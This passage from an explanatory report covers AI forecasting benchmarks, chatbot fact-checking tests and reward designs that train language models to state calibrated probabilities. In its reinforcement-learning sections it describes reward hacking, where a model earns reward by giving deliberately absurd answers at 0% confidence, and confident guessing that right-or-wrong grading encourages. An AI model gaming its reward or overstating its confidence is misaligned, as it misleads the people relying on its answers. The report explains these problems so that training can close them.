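Newer systems have nearly caught up with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported no statistically significant difference in accuracy between superforecasters and the best systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*).

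Since March, ForecastBench has converted Brier scores to an index on which higher is better. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula:

index = 100 × (1 − √average Brier score)

On ForecastBench, a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one that always answers 50% scores 50. The benchmark adjusts scores for question difficulty because the systems don't all answer the same questions.

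The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment between different sets of questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems have kept improving while the human score has stayed fixed. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result. But the institute lists the same weakness among its caveats and planned to collect new human forecasts in the fall.

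*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) shows that forecasters can do well on many ForecastBench questions by copying a market price, a problem that matters more for disputes. Half of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and forecasters see a recent market price for each one. Submitting that price unchanged would score about 71 on the index. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after correcting for the number of entries tested. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, barely better than always answering 50%.

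Nobody runs a market on whether Norvane skipped its test, so an assistant has no price to start from. An assistant could do better than the 51.5 suggests, because those baseline models couldn't search for news. The superforecasters also saw market prices.

A separate live contest produced similar results for the best systems. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The professionals had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. A team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind, so the near tie applies only to the best bots. Most of the leading systems are specialized, and Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them.

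Whether models are overconfident is less settled. Nel's models clearly were, but *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that every model it selected was better calibrated than a market-price baseline, with Brier scores between 0.18 and 0.22. Both studies used models from 2025. Overconfidence worsens the Brier score, so the newest systems couldn't match superforecasters on ordinary forecasting questions if they were badly overconfident on them. They could still be overconfident on other kinds of questions.

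Developers can correct a consistent bias in a system's forecasts after it makes them. Platt scaling, a common method, multiplies the log odds of each new forecast by a constant fitted to past forecasts. For an overconfident system the constant is below 1. A constant of 0.7 would lower 95% to 89% and leave 50% unchanged. The Metaculus synthesis reports that Platt scaling improved bots' average Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. To be much use for new disputes, the correction would have to be fitted to past ones, since a system might be overconfident about accusations and underconfident about elections.

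Some habits recommended for the Norvane case also appear among successful forecasting bots. In a Metaculus survey, 40% of the makers of the top 15 bots said their bots calculated base rates rigorously, compared with 7% in the lower half of the winners. The survey also found that 34% of winners and no non-winners looked up similar resolved questions. These are correlations from 39 responses, so they don't show that the habits caused the success. In two small experiments, prompts with "Bayesian" in their titles did worse than others, so telling a model to use Bayes' rule may not help unless it also has sensible numbers to put in.

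### Two tests of chatbots on false claims

Two tests from August 2026 examined how chatbots answer someone who has just seen a false story, which forecasting benchmarks don't measure. They reached different conclusions. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that the chatbots did "surprisingly well". The British fact-checking charity Full Fact found dozens of major errors and concluded that people can't rely on chatbots to check claims, especially in breaking news.

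NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They chose 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran had spread since December 2025, wrote one neutral and one leading question about each, and put them to six chatbots in July. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. When asked "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?", all six pointed out that the question was wrong. (Russia had shelled it.)

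Full Fact asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models about claims it was checking, just before it published each article. It counted 39 major errors in the first five months. Most of its examples concern images and videos, such as an AI-generated picture of a broken Ryanair cabin window that several models called real.

The results conflict much less than the verdicts. NPR put 30 questions to six chatbots, which makes 180 answers. If a quarter of them failed, that is about 45 failures, more than the 39 Full Fact found. NPR reported a failure rate and compared it with that of search engines, which did worse. Full Fact didn't say how many answers it had collected, so readers can't calculate an error rate from its count.

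The timing also differed. Full Fact asked its questions before publishing its own debunking, while NPR asked in July about stories up to seven months old that NewsGuard had already fact-checked. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains that chatbots start citing debunks and reliable reporting as these appear, so repeating a test weeks later will probably produce different answers. When Full Fact repeated its questions after publication, some models gave corrected answers that cited its articles, and others kept making the same mistake.

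Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated Gemini models through a channel for developers. The criticism is fair, since two of the three Gemini models came from the 2.5 generation. Google also said that when it retested the same claims on its public website, Gemini debunked them. But Full Fact's articles were available by then, so the retest doesn't show how Gemini would have answered on the first day.

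Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* shows that models check claims far better when they are given published fact checks. It describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims that PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, had rated on a six-point scale. The best setup scored 0.90 out of 1 when the models received relevant material from a curated database, up from 0.27 without it. But the database held summaries of PolitiFact's own fact checks, so the models were often reading the answer. The result shows that models can use a good article once somebody has written it, which nobody has yet done for a breaking dispute. The chatbots' good performance on NPR's leading questions probably also depended on such articles, since false premises caused far more trouble when Suzgun and colleagues tested same-day news.

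The testers also had to decide how to score hedged answers. Meta AI treated one false story as a report by a French magazine and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation. NPR counts such a mixed answer as a failure, which is reasonable when the story is known to be false. Other graders define failure more broadly. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, which presents the company's own benchmark, reports that 90% of chatbot answers about the midterm elections were flawed, but a partisan lean or a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet was enough for an answer to count as flawed.

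Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* comes closer to testing calibrated answers. For ten weeks its staff put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day and graded, among other things, whether the answers expressed uncertainty and stayed consistent. None of the chatbots repeated the central misinformation on the sensitive topics, but some presented outdated rules as current. The questions covered subjects such as voter ID and asylum support, for which Full Fact could write a benchmark answer in advance.

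### What the tests leave out

None of these tests measures how well a model estimates the probability that an unnamed insider is telling the truth. Skill at forecasting may not carry over to that task, because forecasting benchmarks cover future events that will become public, while the insider's claim concerns a past event that someone is hiding. Alexander reports that about a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the stock market, than at ordinary forecasts.

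Another limitation of the propaganda test is that all 15 of its stories were false. An assistant that called every story false would get a perfect score, even though it would also have denied true stories such as the capture of Nicolás Maduro. A test for disputes needs both true and false accusations, in proportions the assistant can't guess.

The test should also continue after the first answer because, as Li and colleagues point out, a percentage alone doesn't show how much new evidence will change it. In the Norvane case, the tester could record the 36% estimate, add the former engineer's account, and check whether the estimate rises to about 66%. Adding a fourth copy of the newsletter item should not change the estimate.

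### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares this to an exam in which students do best by guessing whenever they are unsure. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than "I don't know" earns. A model trained or selected to do well on such tests therefore learns to guess, and to do so confidently, because hedging earns nothing either.

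OpenAI's summary of the paper compares two models on a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong and almost never declined to answer. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and only 26% wrong, because it declined 52% of the time. A leaderboard that counted only correct answers would rank o4-mini above GPT-5-thinking-mini.

Setting the reward to 1 minus the squared error (the Brier score) removes this incentive. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to the claim that Norvane skipped the test. If it reports 60%, its reward is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 when the claim is true and 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 when it is false, for an average of (0.6 × 0.84) + (0.4 × 0.64) = 0.76. If it reports 100%, its reward is 1 when the claim is true and 0 when it is false, for an average of 0.60.

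| The model says | Average reward if the true chance is 60% |
|---|---|
| 40% | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.75 |
| 60% | 0.76 |
| 70% | 0.75 |
| 80% | 0.72 |
| 100% | 0.60 |

When the true chance is 60%, answering 60% gets the best expected score. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper, meaning that forecasters expect their best score when they state their real credence. Any other answer loses the square of its distance from the true chance, so claiming certainty loses 0.16, while being ten points off loses only 0.01. This reward quickly discourages wild overconfidence, but teaching the difference between 60% and 70% takes many examples.

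### Reinforcement learning with a calibration reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models this way. Reinforcement learning has a model attempt a task many times and makes the better attempts more likely in future. In their version:

1. The model receives a question with a known answer. It writes out its reasoning, an answer and its confidence q that the answer is right, and does this several times.
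2. A program marks each answer c = 1 if it is right and c = 0 if it is wrong.
3. Each attempt earns c − (q − c)². A right answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99, a right answer with 60% earns 0.84, a wrong answer with 60% earns −0.36, and a wrong answer with 90% earns −0.81.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts with above-average rewards become more likely and the rest less likely. It then repeats the process with thousands of other questions.

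The model learns to say 60% from many questions that look equally uncertain, about six in ten of which it answers correctly. A single question can't teach it this, because 100% would have scored higher if the answer was right, and 0% would have scored higher if it was wrong.

The first c in the formula prevents a model from earning reward for deliberately wrong answers. If the reward were 1 − (q − c)², a model could give an absurd answer, report 0% confidence, and get the full reward every time. With c in place of the 1, a model that reports its true confidence p earns p² on average, so an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 and an absurd one earns nothing. The model does best by giving its most probable answer and its real confidence.

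Some other proper scoring rules don't close the loophole. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer with a 20% chance of being right would average about −0.30, and the model would do better by giving nonsense at 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues therefore require a rule whose penalty is bounded. When the claim is fixed, such as "Norvane skipped the test", the model can't choose what to assess, so the loophole doesn't arise and the plain Brier reward is enough.

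The researchers tested the method on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. One set of questions required combining facts from several paragraphs, and the researchers had deleted necessary paragraphs from some questions, so the model sometimes lacked the evidence it needed. After ordinary right-or-wrong training, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.37. With the calibration reward it was 0.03, and accuracy was almost the same. On mathematics problems the gap fell from 0.26 to 0.10. On types of questions that weren't in the training, ordinary training made the model's calibration worse than it had been before training, while the calibration reward improved it, though a sizable gap remained.

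These questions all had answers that a program could check. Training on real events has to wait for outcomes, but it also seems to work. The Metaculus synthesis reports that Foresight-32B, a model trained on resolved forecasting questions, had a Brier score of 0.179 on Metaculus questions kept out of its training, compared with 0.211 for a much larger model that was only prompted. Reinforcement learning on outcomes also raised the open model gpt-oss-120b from 38.6 to 45.8 on Metaculus' scale. Both results come from backtests.

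Using the crowd's opinion in place of an outcome is less promising. Metaculus tuned a prompt so that GPT-4.1's forecasts would match those of Metaculus's human users. The tuned prompt matched them better than the original did, but it scored lower on live questions, averaging 2.76 points against the original's 4.71. This result is a reason for developers to be cautious about using expert opinion as the answer key when training on unresolved disputes.

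### Long answers and declining to answer

A good answer about Norvane is a paragraph with several claims, some hedged in words, so a reward for one number covers only part of it. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, found a way to reward the whole paragraph. They first trained a Llama 2 model on examples with confidence statements in the text, such as "I estimate a 30% chance". The model then wrote a passage on a topic, and a second model, simulating a reader, used the passage to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The first model's reward depended on how well those probabilities matched the truth.

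This penalizes both passages that state false claims as fact and passages that put "may" in front of everything. The trained model wrote better-calibrated passages than models trained only for factual accuracy, and its answers were about as accurate. For Norvane, the simulated reader could assign a probability to each of claims A to D after reading the assistant's answer. Developers would still have to check with people, who may read words like "likely" differently from a simulated reader.

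A model can also learn when to decline. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the penalty for mistakes in the question. For a confidence threshold t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's confidence is p, answering earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is positive only when p is above t. At a threshold of 75%, a mistake loses 3 points, so a model with 60% confidence would lose 0.6 points on average by answering and should decline.

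*TruthRL* (Wei et al., 2025) trained models with a simpler scoring rule that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining to answer and −1 for a mistake. It reports about 29% fewer false statements than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

Such rewards suit open questions like which engineer cancelled the test, where there are dozens of possible names and a wrong one could harm someone. They work badly for yes-or-no claims. At least one of the two answers always has a 50% or higher chance of being right, so a model never gains by declining under Wei's reward. With a 75% threshold, a model with 62% credence in claim B would decline to answer, although the customer who should wait if the probability is above 10% needs that estimate. For these claims, developers should reward a stated probability and keep "I don't know" for questions the evidence doesn't bear on at all.

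### Building a training set of past disputes

No developer appears to have published a training set of past insider disputes that includes the sources as they stood at the time and the later outcomes. The rest of this section proposes one, using invented figures in the examples.

The collectors would start with a fixed list of outlets and a fixed period, and take all or a random sample of the stories in which unnamed people accuse someone inside an organization. Ahern and Sosyura similarly collected merger rumors regardless of how they turned out. For each story, the collectors would save every relevant page as it stood on the first evening, after a week and after six months. They would split the story into claims and write down what would settle each one before looking at the outcome. Two or more graders would then mark each claim true, false or unresolved, without seeing any model's answers.

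During training, the assistant would see only the pages from one date, give a credence in each claim, and receive a reward of 1 minus the squared error. The developers would keep whole disputes out of training for the final evaluation. If they split the claims from one dispute between the two, the assistant could learn in training that Norvane skipped the test, then be asked in the final evaluation whether the chief executive knew. The final evaluation should also use disputes that began after the training cutoff.

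Leaked outcomes would do more damage in training than in an ordinary test, where they inflate the score. In training, they teach the model to be confident, and it will stay confident in a live dispute where nothing leaks. Leaks can come from the model's memory, a page that an editor has updated, or the wording of a claim, such as a mention of "the missing log" when the dispute is about whether the log was missing. One check is to ask the model about each dispute with all the pages removed. If its answers are clearly better than the base rate, it probably remembers the outcomes or can guess them from the wording.

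Claims that never resolve are a harder problem, because those that do resolve aren't a representative sample. Suppose 200 companies are accused of skipping a test, and half of them did it. Lawsuits and regulators confirm 60 of the 100 true accusations, but only 20 of the 100 innocent companies prove their innocence. Of the 80 resolved claims, 75% are true, so a model trained on them would learn to assign a 75% probability to such accusations when only half are true. If developers knew that true claims resolve 60% of the time and false ones 20%, they could correct for this by giving each resolved false claim three times the weight of a true one. Nobody knows those rates, but researchers could estimate them by choosing a few dozen unresolved claims at random and working hard to settle them, for example by interviewing former employees years later.

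A set of cases built from famous scandals such as Watergate would teach an assistant to trust leaks too much, while one built from famous press errors, such as the report of a Russian missile strike on Poland, would teach it to trust them too little. Sampling disputes by date avoids both problems, although most of the disputes will be dull and some will concern companies with little other coverage.

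If graders share a bias, a model could learn it from their labels, and a test marked by the same graders would miss it. Suppose half of 100 accusations against executives are true, but the graders distrust executives and mark 10 of the 50 false ones as true. The answer key then shows 60 true claims. A model trained on it would learn to assign such claims a 60% probability when the right figure is 50%, and a calibration test with the same graders would rate it as perfect. Developers could recruit graders with opposing sympathies, have them mark the same claims separately, and look at the direction of their disagreements. They could also hide the names of the parties, although graders will recognize some of the disputes. When opposing graders can't agree after seeing all the evidence, the claim should count as unresolved.

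The set would have to be large. Detecting a five-percentage-point error among claims that an assistant puts at 70% takes roughly 340 independent claims, and claims from the same dispute aren't independent. A few hundred disputes might therefore be enough to reveal serious overconfidence but not to correct small errors at every level of confidence.

Invented disputes could supply some of the missing cases. A program could decide at random whether a fictional company skipped a test, create witnesses and people who pass on their claims, all with known error rates, and write the resulting news stories. It could then calculate the correct credence exactly, with no leaked answers and no unresolved claims. Such disputes could teach a model to count three copies of a report as one, but not how often real insiders lie, because the programmer chose that rate.
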